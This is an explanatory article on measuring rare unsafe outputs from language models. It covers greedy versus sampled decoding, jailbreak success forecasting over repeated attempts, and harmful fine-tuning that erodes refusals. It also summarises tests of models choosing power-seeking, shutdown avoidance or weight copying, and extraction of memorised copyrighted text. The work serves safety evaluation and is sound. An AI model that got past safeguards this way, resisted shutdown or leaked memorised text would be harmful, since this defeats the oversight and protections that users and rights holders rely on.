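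A method that changes token probabilities can prevent more harmful answers. SafeDecoding, which raises the probability of refusal tokens, got Llama to refuse 93.4% of the same harmful prompts. But with SafeDecoding, Llama answered only 70.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 91.9% under refusal-gated decoding, and only 33.9% of JailbreakBench's. A developer who wants to fix systematic failures has to change these probabilities, which risks more mistaken refusals.

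### When the top token stays the same

The gap between greedy and sampled behaviour can also grow after release. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and harmful examples in that data can undo its safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, proposed a defence in which the company first trains the model so that a later training step on harmful data has less effect.

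*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* (ICML 2026) found that a model protected by Booster can look safe under greedy decoding after an attacker trains it on harmful data, yet still give harmful answers when sampled. The training moves probability from refusal tokens to compliance tokens, but a refusal token is still the most likely, a pattern the paper calls compliant leakage. Booster accounts for only one step of harmful training at a time, not for the shift that builds up over many steps.

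A model with only two possible openings, "Sorry" and "Sure", is enough to show the effect. The numbers are invented.

| Stage | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Greedy response | At least one "Sure" in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.95 | 0.05 | refusal | 40% |
| After the attack | 0.55 | 0.45 | refusal | 99.7% |
| After slightly more harmful training | 0.49 | 0.51 | compliance | 99.9% |

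The attack makes compliance nine times as likely in a single sample but doesn't change the result of a greedy test. That result changes only in the last step, when the sampled failure rate rises by just six percentage points. After the attack, the model still complies in 40% of samples at T = 0.5 and 12% at T = 0.1, because the two tokens are now so close in probability.

Refusal-gated decoding would work well on the model in the middle row, since it would find "Sorry" and return the greedy refusal, but it would be useless on the model in the last row. The study of Booster instead adds a defence during fine-tuning that counters the leakage throughout the attack. This defence consistently reduced harmful answers under sampling.

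Harmful fine-tuning often changes the top token as well. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) added up the probabilities of 22 refusal openings in five models. The total was between 0.52 and 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning and between 0.03 and 0.07 afterwards. With so little probability on refusals, greedy decoding will rarely begin with one. The paper's defence restored the total to between 0.34 and 0.77. At the low end of that range, a refusal could still be the top-ranked opening, but most samples would begin with something else.

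Sun and colleagues found that the poisoned models they tested misbehaved about equally often under greedy decoding and sampling, so greedy decoding doesn't always miss trained-in misbehaviour. Whether it does depends on how far training has moved the model's output probabilities, which a tester can't know without measuring them.

### The case against greedy safety tests

Joshi and colleagues argue from examples like these that a safety assessment based only on greedy decoding is incomplete. If the greedy response to a prompt is safe, a greedy test records zero risk for that prompt, even if the model gives a harmful response in a substantial fraction of samples.

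The main evidence is a comparison of one greedy response per prompt with eight sampled responses. The prompts include both direct harmful requests and requests disguised as stories or role-play.

| Model | Greedy failure rate | Any-of-8 failure rate | Prompts that failed only when sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15% |
| Vicuna 7B | 52% | 70% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 25% |
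| Gemma 2 9B | 19% | 45% | 26% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 13% | 40% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 3% | 28% | 25% |

Joshi and colleagues say these results come from simulations, so they are weak evidence of how often the named models fail. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B are also much higher than those in Howard and colleagues' experiment. In the table, about 28% of the prompts with a safe greedy response got a harmful response at least once in eight samples. Howard and colleagues found at least one answer in ten samples for only 3.2% of refused prompts at T = 1, and they counted harmless answers too. Part of the difference is probably because Joshi and colleagues used disguised requests, while Howard and colleagues used plain ones.

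Even if the figures are right, they compare one greedy attempt with eight sampled ones, so they don't show that sampling is riskier for someone who asks once. The 2023 jailbreak study had the same problem. Every failed prompt had at least one harmful response out of eight, so the single-sample rate must be at least an eighth of the any-of-8 rate. That minimum is 3.5% for DeepSeek, slightly above its greedy rate of 3%, and 4% for Llama, below its greedy rate of 6%. For a single request to Llama, sampling could therefore be either safer or less safe.

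Joshi and colleagues sometimes treat greedy decoding and a single random sample as the same thing. Their charts of risk against the number of samples use the formula 1 − (1−p)^k and label the curve for k = 1 as greedy evaluation. With k = 1, the formula gives p, the failure rate for one random sample. The greedy failure rate can be higher, as it was for the earlier prompt where "Sure" had a probability of 0.40.

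They also claim that greedy decoding misses more of the risk in stronger models. Their measure is the share of prompts that fail only under sampling divided by the any-of-8 rate, which is 20% for Phi-2 and 89% for DeepSeek. But from Mistral onwards, this ratio rises because greedy failures fall from 30% to 3%, while the share of prompts that fail only under sampling stays between 25% and 27%. Over the same five models, the any-of-8 rate falls from 55% to 28%, so the models that look safest under greedy decoding are also the safest under repeated sampling. The figures support a narrower warning, that a very low greedy failure rate may leave out most of the prompts on which a persistent user could succeed.

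### What reproducibility is good for

The usual defence of testing at temperature zero is that tests need to be repeatable. If a developer updates the serving software and one refusal turns into an answer, the developer can use a greedy test to find the exact prompt and the token where the response changed. Under sampling, the same change could be due to chance, and the developer might need many responses to find out. Thinking Machines Lab presented its method for making responses identical across server loads partly as a way to provide this kind of reliability.

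Joshi and colleagues accept much of this. They consider exact repeatability essential for checking software updates, for working out after an incident what a system did, and for some forms of reinforcement learning. But they object to making it the default for products and safety assessments, and recommend that developers instead aim for failure rates that stay stable across repeats of the whole sampling procedure.

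Kadadekar tested a harmful draft model under greedy decoding, where the draft model should have no effect on the text. Even one unexplained difference would therefore have pointed to a bug. But the test could not detect any influence that a draft model has only under sampling.

Repeatability doesn't require greedy decoding, so the two sides disagree less than the title of *Stochastic CHAOS* suggests. With batch-invariant kernels and fixed random draws, sampled responses will also be identical across runs. A developer can then draw ten responses per prompt, count the failures and reproduce each one later. Joshi and colleagues distinguish sampling from rounding noise early in their paper, but in their experiments they equate the Thinking Machines approach with greedy decoding. Most of their evidence is against relying on the greedy response and applies much less to making software repeatable.

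For failures that depend on the opening, a tester with access to the model's probabilities can avoid sampling. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* adds up the probabilities of refusal openings, which gives a repeatable number. In the example of compliant leakage, that number would have fallen from 0.95 to 0.55 while the greedy response stayed the same. However, a refusal that starts by changing the subject or offering help would be miscounted as a possible answer. The tester still needs some complete responses to check that the openings on the list lead to refusals and the others to answers.

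## Estimating rare failures from repeated samples

Ten responses per prompt, as in Howard and colleagues' experiment, are enough to find a failure with p = 0.3 but will almost always miss one with p = 0.0001. A product that received a million such requests a day would still give about 100 unsafe answers. A tester can measure failures this rare by drawing far more responses, extrapolating from a smaller number, or sampling from an altered model that fails more often.

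### What a clean test rules out

If each response to a prompt is unsafe with probability p, the chance that n independent responses are all safe is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability when a test finds no failures. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n once n is above about 30.

| Responses drawn, all safe | 95% upper bound on p |
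|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no adverse events doesn't prove a treatment harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In a safety test, thoroughness depends on the judge. If the judge catches only half of the unsafe responses, the bound doubles to 6/n, and ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes six million draws.

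The rule also works for a set of different prompts, but then it limits only their average p. One safe response to each of 3,000 prompts puts the average p below 0.1%. A prompt that fails half the time could still be among them, because it had an even chance of producing a safe response.

The bootstrap, a common way to calculate error bars, can hide this uncertainty. It resamples the observed results, so a test with no failures gets an interval from 0% to 0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, reports such intervals and notes that the exact upper bound is 3.6%.

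Even when a test finds failures, the estimate can be rough. Ten unsafe responses out of 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1% for p, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Halving its width takes about four times as many responses. OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave by testing them on conversations that resemble real use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this approach also loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

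### From counts to an any-of-k rate

Suppose a tester draws n responses to a prompt and c of them are unsafe. To estimate the chance of at least one failure in k attempts, the tester might substitute the observed rate c/n for p in the formula 1 − (1−p)^k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that this estimate is consistently too low.

The bias can be large. If p = 0.1, the true any-of-10 rate is 65%. A tester who repeatedly drew ten responses and used the observed failure rate in place of p each time would get an average estimate of 49%. About 35% of these tests would find no failures and give an estimate of zero. Tests with unusually many failures can't offset those zeros because their estimates can't exceed 100%.

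Chen and colleagues use a different estimator:

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only safe responses. The estimator was designed for programming tests, where c counts correct programs and the result is called pass@k. For harm, c counts unsafe responses. If two of 100 responses are unsafe, the share of ten-response choices that avoid both is (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 80.9%, so the estimated any-of-10 rate is 19.1%. Averaging these estimates over all prompts gives the any-of-k rate for the test set.

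The estimator is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off, and a prompt with no observed failures gets an estimate of zero for every k. It also requires at least k responses per prompt, so a tester with 100 responses per prompt can't use it to estimate how often at least one of 1,000 responses would fail. Estimating the rate for a k larger than the number of responses requires an assumption about the prompts with few or no observed failures.

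### Extrapolating to more attempts

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The density at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and the average is a/(a+b). When a is below 1, as it often was in the paper's tests, many requests have a p close to zero.

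A request gets through N attempts without a failure with probability (1−p)^N. Multiplying this by the density simply raises the exponent of (1−p) by N, so the average over all requests has a neat form:

any-of-N rate = 1 − B(a, b+N) / B(a, b)

B is the beta function, which makes the density integrate to one. The fraction is the share of requests that have not failed in N attempts. For large N it shrinks roughly as N^(−a), so making ten times as many attempts divides it by about 10^a.

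Feng and colleagues call their method SABER. One of their simulations uses a = 0.4 and b = 4, which gives an average p of about 9%. The table compares the any-of-N rates for this distribution with those for a set in which every request has that same average p.

| Attempts per request | Beta distribution | Same p for every request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
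| 1,000 | 89% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 100% |

From 100 attempts onwards, each tenfold increase divides the remainder by about 2.5, from 26% to 11% and then 4%. A smaller a would make it shrink more slowly. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small a makes risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite.)

Their preferred version measures the any-of-n rate directly and uses the fitted a only to extrapolate to larger n. If the any-of-100 rate is 74% and a is 0.4, the remaining 26% shrinks to about 10% at 1,000 attempts, so the forecast is 90%.

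The test of SABER covered 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the any-of-1,000 rate (the rate of at least one success in 1,000 attempts) with an average error of 1.66 percentage points across the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Putting each request's observed success rate into the any-of-k formula gave an average error of 12.04 points, largely because this treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed.

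SABER's largest error was about six points, on an attack that randomly alters letters and capitals in requests to GPT-4.1-mini. The method predicted 82.5%, and the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low and two were too high, so developers who use SABER should allow for some underestimation.

Feng and colleagues also estimated how many attempts an attacker would need to succeed on 95% of requests. For three combinations, the forecasts based on 200 attempts were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

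In these experiments, the attacker could reword the request for each attempt. The fitted p therefore reflects variation in wording as well as the decoder's random draws, so it describes a persistent attacker better than a user who resends the same text. The fitted a and b would change with a different attack, model, judge or set of requests.

The Beta assumption matters more as the forecast extends further. Under any Beta distribution, the any-of-N rate approaches 100% as N grows, because practically no request has a p of exactly zero. In the earlier worked example, 75 of the 100 prompts could never fail, so the true rate would level off at 25%.

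A single Beta distribution also fitted poorly in *Depth, Not Breadth*. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many others never did in 100. The paper therefore added a separate group of requests with p = 0. But 100 attempts can't distinguish p = 0 from p = 0.0001. A request with p = 0.0001 has a 99% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts, but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100,000. Models with and without the extra group could therefore fit the same data but give very different predictions for a very persistent attacker. Feng and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to 1,000 attempts, which is too few to show which kind of model is right.

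### Extrapolating to more prompts

After release, a model receives requests that nobody tested, and some may be much riskier than anything in the test set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how risky the worst of these requests will be.

Each query has an elicitation probability, p. The value of p that one query in 100 exceeds is roughly the highest p to expect in a batch of 100. For a batch of 100,000, the relevant value is the one that a single query in 100,000 exceeds, which a test of 1,000 queries can't measure directly.

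Jones and colleagues estimate it with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution takes one of three standard shapes. They convert each p to a score of −log(−log p) and assume that the upper end of the scores takes one of these shapes, the Gumbel. Near the top, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

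Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore divides −log p by the same factor, which is two in the invented figures below.

| Number of queries | Highest p to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 |

A developer who tested 1,000 of these queries with one response each would almost certainly see no failures. But among 100,000 queries, the developer should expect one that fails in about one of every ten responses.

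The main experiments covered requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, the versions before assistant training. Sampling would have taken too much compute for such small probabilities, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities. That calculation leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

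The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

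They also forecast the aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries. This is the chance of at least one harmful response when each query is sampled once. Forecasts from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve. The aggregate risk can be high even when no single query has a high p.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku used sampled responses, typically 100 per query, and counted a response as useful if it contained a keyword for the substance. This method is closer to how a developer would test a product, although a keyword doesn't guarantee that the instructions work. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest p would exceed one half.

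The second group of behaviours was seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying the model's own weights or important information elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer, under 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Estimates of the highest p were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve.

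When a model chooses between two options, greedy decoding picks the misaligned answer if its probability p is above one half. Jones and colleagues could forecast these systematic failures even when no system prompt in the test had produced one, but they used the model's exact probabilities to do so. The greedy answers alone would all have been "safe" in such a test, and would not have shown how close the riskiest prompts came to one half.

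The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the tested ones. This assumption fails if an attacker learns which requests work or if a new group of users has different needs. The fit also depends on just ten queries, so a different test set can give a different result. The paper's aim is to forecast risks over billions of queries, but its longest forecasts covered only hundreds of thousands. Using the method for billions therefore means extending the straight line well beyond the evidence.

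### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to measure a small p with fewer responses. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration.

The researchers alter the model with a form of activation steering. They compare its average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, and the difference gives a direction associated with refusal. Partly removing that direction as the model writes makes it refuse less.

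Counting the steered model's harmful answers would greatly overstate the risk. Each one therefore gets a weight, equal to the probability of that exact text under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model. For k responses x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is

(1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × P_original(xᵢ) / P_steered(xᵢ)

where h is 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the steered model does so half the time. In 500 responses from each, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing no failures from the original model but sees about 250 from the steered one. If steering makes every harmful text 5,000 times as likely, the tester weights each failure by 1/5,000, or 0.0002, and estimates the original model's failure rate as 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001.

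Angell and colleagues tried this on 313 harmful requests and five open models at T = 1. Estimates from 1,000 steered responses mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, and it saved the most responses when the behaviour was rare.

Real weights vary much more than in this example. If the steered model seldom produces a kind of harmful answer that the original model does produce, most samples will not include it and the estimate will usually be too low. When the answer does appear, its large weight can make the estimate far too high.

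Long responses make this worse because the weight is a product over all tokens. A 5% difference in probability at each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, changes the weight by a factor of more than 17,000. One of Angell and colleagues' remedies is to switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. From then on both models give the same probabilities, so later tokens don't affect the weight. This works well for refusals, because the opening usually determines whether the model complies, but it may work less well for failures that develop later.

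Their smallest estimates are also unverified. The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary responses, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below 0.0001. Some reported estimates are as low as five in a trillion.

The best evidence for events this rare comes from Yang, Mittal and colleagues' *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). They train the model's weights to make the event more likely, rather than steering activations, and limit the changes when the importance weights become unstable. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, theirs doesn't need examples of the unwanted behaviour, which may be hard to find if the behaviour is very rare.

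Yang and colleagues tested their method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in the group that was easiest to check, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. Its errors were still substantial. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than one in ten million typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The team chose events whose true probabilities could be checked, such as the presence of certain tokens, and used models with at most about 2.6 billion parameters. It is unclear how well the method would work for harmful answers from a large model.

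A precise estimate of p for one wording may also poorly predict p for the same request worded differently. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 harmless-looking variations of each request that were not meant as jailbreaks. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated p rose from about one in a million to 0.19 with the riskiest wording.

They used these variations to predict the highest p among unseen queries, with good results. But they split the 7,725 variations at random, so the test set and the unseen set probably both contained many rewordings of the same requests. Predicting the risk of new requests is likely to be harder.

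Both importance-sampling methods require access to the model's weights, so only the developer can use them on a closed model. Angell and colleagues studied only single questions to models that don't reason before answering, and left longer conversations and reasoning models to future work.

### When the judge is wrong

Sampling more responses makes an estimate more precise, but what it measures is how often the judge labels a response unsafe. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of k harmless responses is

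1 − (1−f)^k

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 39.5% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses and a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100. A perfectly safe model would therefore have a measured any-of-100 failure rate of 63%.

This helps explain why, when Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses per request, keyword matching flagged 100% of requests and a model judge flagged 50%. If the model judge was right, the keyword rule wrongly flagged half of the requests. A false-positive rate of around 5% per response would be enough to cause this, because it gives a chance of over 99% of at least one error in 100 responses. Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking a judge on the whole procedure, including the selection of the worst response, because its accuracy on single responses can be misleading.

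Errors add up more slowly if they are concentrated in certain prompts. If the judge always misreads the responses to 1% of prompts and never misreads the rest, the false any-of-k rate stays at 1% for every k. A tester can find out whether errors are concentrated this way by having people read flagged responses from many prompts.

Judge errors also affect the average p. If the true p is 0.1% and the judge flags 1% of harmless responses, the measured rate is about 1.1%, and more than 90% of the flagged responses are harmless. Importance sampling doesn't help, because its estimate converges to the same 1.1%. Reading the flagged responses helps and is often practical, since 10,000 responses would produce only about 110 of them.

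### Whether a few draws are enough

In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) recommend far fewer responses. They drew up to five per prompt from four small models, and the any-of-k rate rose most over the first few draws. They conclude that about three responses are enough to reveal most of the harmful behaviour a tester could observe in practice.

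The curve inevitably levels off somewhat as draws are added. If a prompt fails with probability p on each draw, its first failure comes on the kth draw with probability p(1−p)^(k−1). For p = 0.5, this falls from 50% on the first draw to 3% on the fifth, so three draws find most such prompts. For p = 0.01, it only falls from 1% to 0.96%. A curve that flattens after three draws therefore shows that the tester has found most of the prompts that fail often, but it provides almost no information about prompts that fail one time in a hundred.

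Luo and Gowda stopped at five draws and used simple rules to judge the responses, so their data can't be used to estimate rare failures. Gemma, one of the safer models, produced only four successful jailbreaks. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, the success curves were still rising after 100 attempts. Taking three draws is better than taking one and needs little extra compute, but it doesn't support a claim that failures are rare.

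A tester with a limited budget could also draw more responses to some prompts than to others. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the results of a few initial draws and the similarities between prompts to decide which prompts to sample further. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries whose p is unlikely to be among the highest, since their forecast uses only the top ten values.

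### What greedy responses can't measure

A greedy test can't provide any of these estimates. Repeating it adds no random draws, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply, and a safe greedy response is compatible with almost any failure probability p.

The forecasting methods also need values of p strictly between 0 and 1. If every request has a recorded rate of 0 or 1, the best-fitting Beta distribution puts all its weight on those two values and predicts the same any-of-N rate for every N. In Jones and colleagues' method, a p of 0 or 1 gives an infinite score, so no line can be fitted. Greedy decoding from a steered model would produce only one text per prompt, so importance sampling would miss every other harmful answer.

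Angell and colleagues compared one greedy response to each of the 313 requests with 10,000 sampled ones. Their results show how much unsafe behaviour can be missing from greedy responses.

| Model | Harmful greedy response | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
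| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Apart from one tie, the greedy test ranks the models in the same order as the 10,000 samples, but it gives little idea of how much they differ. Phi-4 gave harmful greedy responses to about three requests and Llama 3.1 to about five, yet the shares of requests that drew at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples were 27% and 74%. The two columns differ in the number of attempts as well as in the decoder, as in the study of 49 decoder settings.

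The figures in the last column are also very sensitive to judge errors. If errors were independent, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of safe requests. The judge can't have been that unreliable on Olmo's responses, because Olmo's rate is only 17.9%, but it may have made more mistakes on models whose refusals are less clear.

Researchers can still use greedy decoding to measure how rare a failing prompt is. Eshra and colleagues generate random prompts and look for extremely long or repetitive responses, which waste computing power. They keep the prompts with the most extreme responses, create variations whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, four stages reach behaviour that one random prompt in 10,000 would cause. They applied this method to ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude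 Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 responses per estimate.

All the randomness in this method comes from the choice of prompt. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often failures would happen in real use. A low figure means that few of these prompts have an extreme greedy response, but many of the others could still produce an extreme response under sampling.

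## Memorised text recovered with and without sampling

Estimating a small failure probability usually takes many samples and a reliable judge, but neither is necessary when the unwanted output is one known text. Language models memorise some passages from their training data, including private details and parts of copyrighted books, and can repeat them word for word. A researcher who has the original passage can calculate the exact probability that the model will reproduce it, and can also check whether greedy decoding produces it.

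The standard test for memorised text is called discoverable extraction. Researchers take a passage from the training data, usually 100 tokens long, and prompt the model with the first 50 tokens (the prefix). The model continues with greedy decoding, and the passage counts as extracted only if the next 50 tokens (the suffix) match exactly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) write in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that the release reports for Gemini and Llama models include this test. Most studies use models that only continue a text, so refusals, which Larsen found especially unstable on copyright requests, don't affect the results.

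### Calculating p in one pass

The model reproduces the suffix only if the decoder picks the right token at every step. For a suffix s₁ to s₅₀, the probability is therefore a product:

p = P(s₁ | prefix) × P(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × P(s₅₀ | prefix, s₁, …, s₄₉)

Researchers find these probabilities by running the whole passage through the model once and recording the probability of each actual next token. Temperature and cut-offs only change how logits become probabilities, so the same pass gives p for any decoder setting. With a top-k cut-off of 40, the usual choice in this research, p is exactly zero if any token in the suffix ranks below 40th. Hayes and colleagues checked the calculation by sampling 1,000 continuations of each of 250 passages, and the results matched.

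Because such products shrink quickly, even a p of 0.1% requires an average of about 0.87 per token.

Greedy decoding reproduces the suffix exactly when every token in it ranks first. A lower-ranked token can't have a probability above 50%, because the top-ranked token is at least as likely, so p for a suffix containing one can't be above 50% either. The greedy test therefore finds every passage with a p above 50%. It also finds passages with a much lower p, such as one with 50 top-ranked tokens at 0.9 each, which would appear in only about one of 200 samples.

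### A passage that greedy decoding misses

Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. The first 36 tokens of the suffix all ranked first, but the 37th ranked second. Greedy decoding picked a different token there, and the rest of its text diverged from the original. All the remaining tokens ranked first, so it would have completed the suffix if it had picked the right 37th token. With sampling at T = 1 and a top-k cut-off of 40, each attempt had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix. A user would need about six attempts on average, and 17 for a 95% chance of success.

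Lowering the temperature doesn't steadily reduce leakage of such a passage. The table shows two invented 50-token suffixes, with only two possible tokens at each step. In suffix A, every correct token has probability 0.97 at T = 1. Suffix B is the same except that one correct token has probability 0.40 and the alternative has 0.60.

| Temperature | p for suffix A | p for suffix B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 9% |
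| 0.5 | 95% | 29% |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | 16% |
| 0.1 | practically 100% | 1.7% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

A lower temperature makes the decoder more likely to pick each of the 49 top-ranked tokens in suffix B and less likely to pick the one second-ranked token. At first, the gain on the 49 tokens outweighs the loss on the other. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would more than triple the leakage of this passage, even though greedy decoding never reproduces it.

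### How many draws sampling needs to catch up

*Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Tiwari and Suh, 2024), an early comparison, tested Llama and OPT models on five sets of 10,000 to 15,000 training passages. Some of the suffixes the models had to reproduce were 50 tokens long, and others were four-token names of people, places or organisations. On the first attempt, greedy decoding leaked more passages than any of the randomised decoders. The randomised decoders overtook it after 3 to 81 draws per passage, and within about 20 in all but one case. For an attacker with 30 attempts per passage, the usual single-attempt rate understated leakage by a factor of up to 2.14.

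Tiwari and Suh counted a passage as leaked after X draws if its p was above 1/X. This is a simplification, since a passage with a p of exactly 1/X has only about a 63% chance of appearing in X draws, but it shouldn't change the overall pattern. Greedy decoding raises p to 1 for passages like suffix A and lowers it to zero for passages like suffix B. The first effect was larger in these tests, so temperature zero increased leakage to users who asked once and reduced it only for users who kept trying.

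Hayes and colleagues found a similar pattern with 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public collection of a company's correspondence. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of them under greedy decoding. With sampling, it took about 17 attempts per passage for the same share of passages to each have at least an even chance of being reproduced, and about 169 for each to have a 99.9% chance. Both figures correspond to a p of about 4%, so the greedy test counted about as many passages as a test that required a p of at least 4%, though not necessarily the same ones.

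With unlimited attempts, sampling could produce 9.04% of the passages, seven times the greedy rate. For Pythia 12B, the greedy rate was 3.07% and the maximum was 16.07%. Hayes and colleagues conclude that greedy decoding underestimates extraction more for larger models. The gap does widen in percentage points, but the greedy rate rose from 14% to 19% of the maximum. The maximum also includes passages with a very small p, which may be predictable text that the model never memorised.

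To test whether the model was reproducing emails only because they were predictable, the researchers repeated the calculation on emails that were not in the training data. After 500,000 attempts per passage, only 0.3% of these had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. Most of the training-email matches at that level therefore came from memorisation.

The choice of test can also change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same collection, but under sampling GPT-Neo leaked more at every number of attempts.

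### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied the calculation to 200 books and 14 models. They calculated p for a 50-token suffix every ten characters through each book, and counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. The table shows how much of two books lay within suffixes whose p was above each of three higher thresholds.

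| Model and book | p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, first *Harry Potter* book | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B, first *Harry Potter* book | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

Most of the books resembled *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel whose author sued Meta. Greedy decoding on the same passages would certainly recover the 43% of the *Harry Potter* book with a p above 50%, ignoring exact ties. It might or might not recover another 48% of the book, which had a p between 1% and 50% at best.

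The threshold of 0.1% is cautious. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage in books published after the models' training had a p as high as one in a quadrillion. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) likewise treats one reproduction in 1,000 attempts as strong evidence of memorisation.

Cooper and colleagues also recovered almost the entire *Harry Potter* book without random sampling, using beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of only one. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy. The researchers intervened only at the ends of chapters, to supply the next chapter heading. Removing randomness therefore does not prevent a model from leaking text it has memorised this strongly.

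At the other extreme, a model can memorise text that nobody could extract by sampling. In a follow-up study, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared books from the training data with newer books by the same authors. After removing quotations from older works, they used the highest p in each newer book as a baseline for how probable a passage could be without memorisation. For Llama 3.1 70B, these baselines were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

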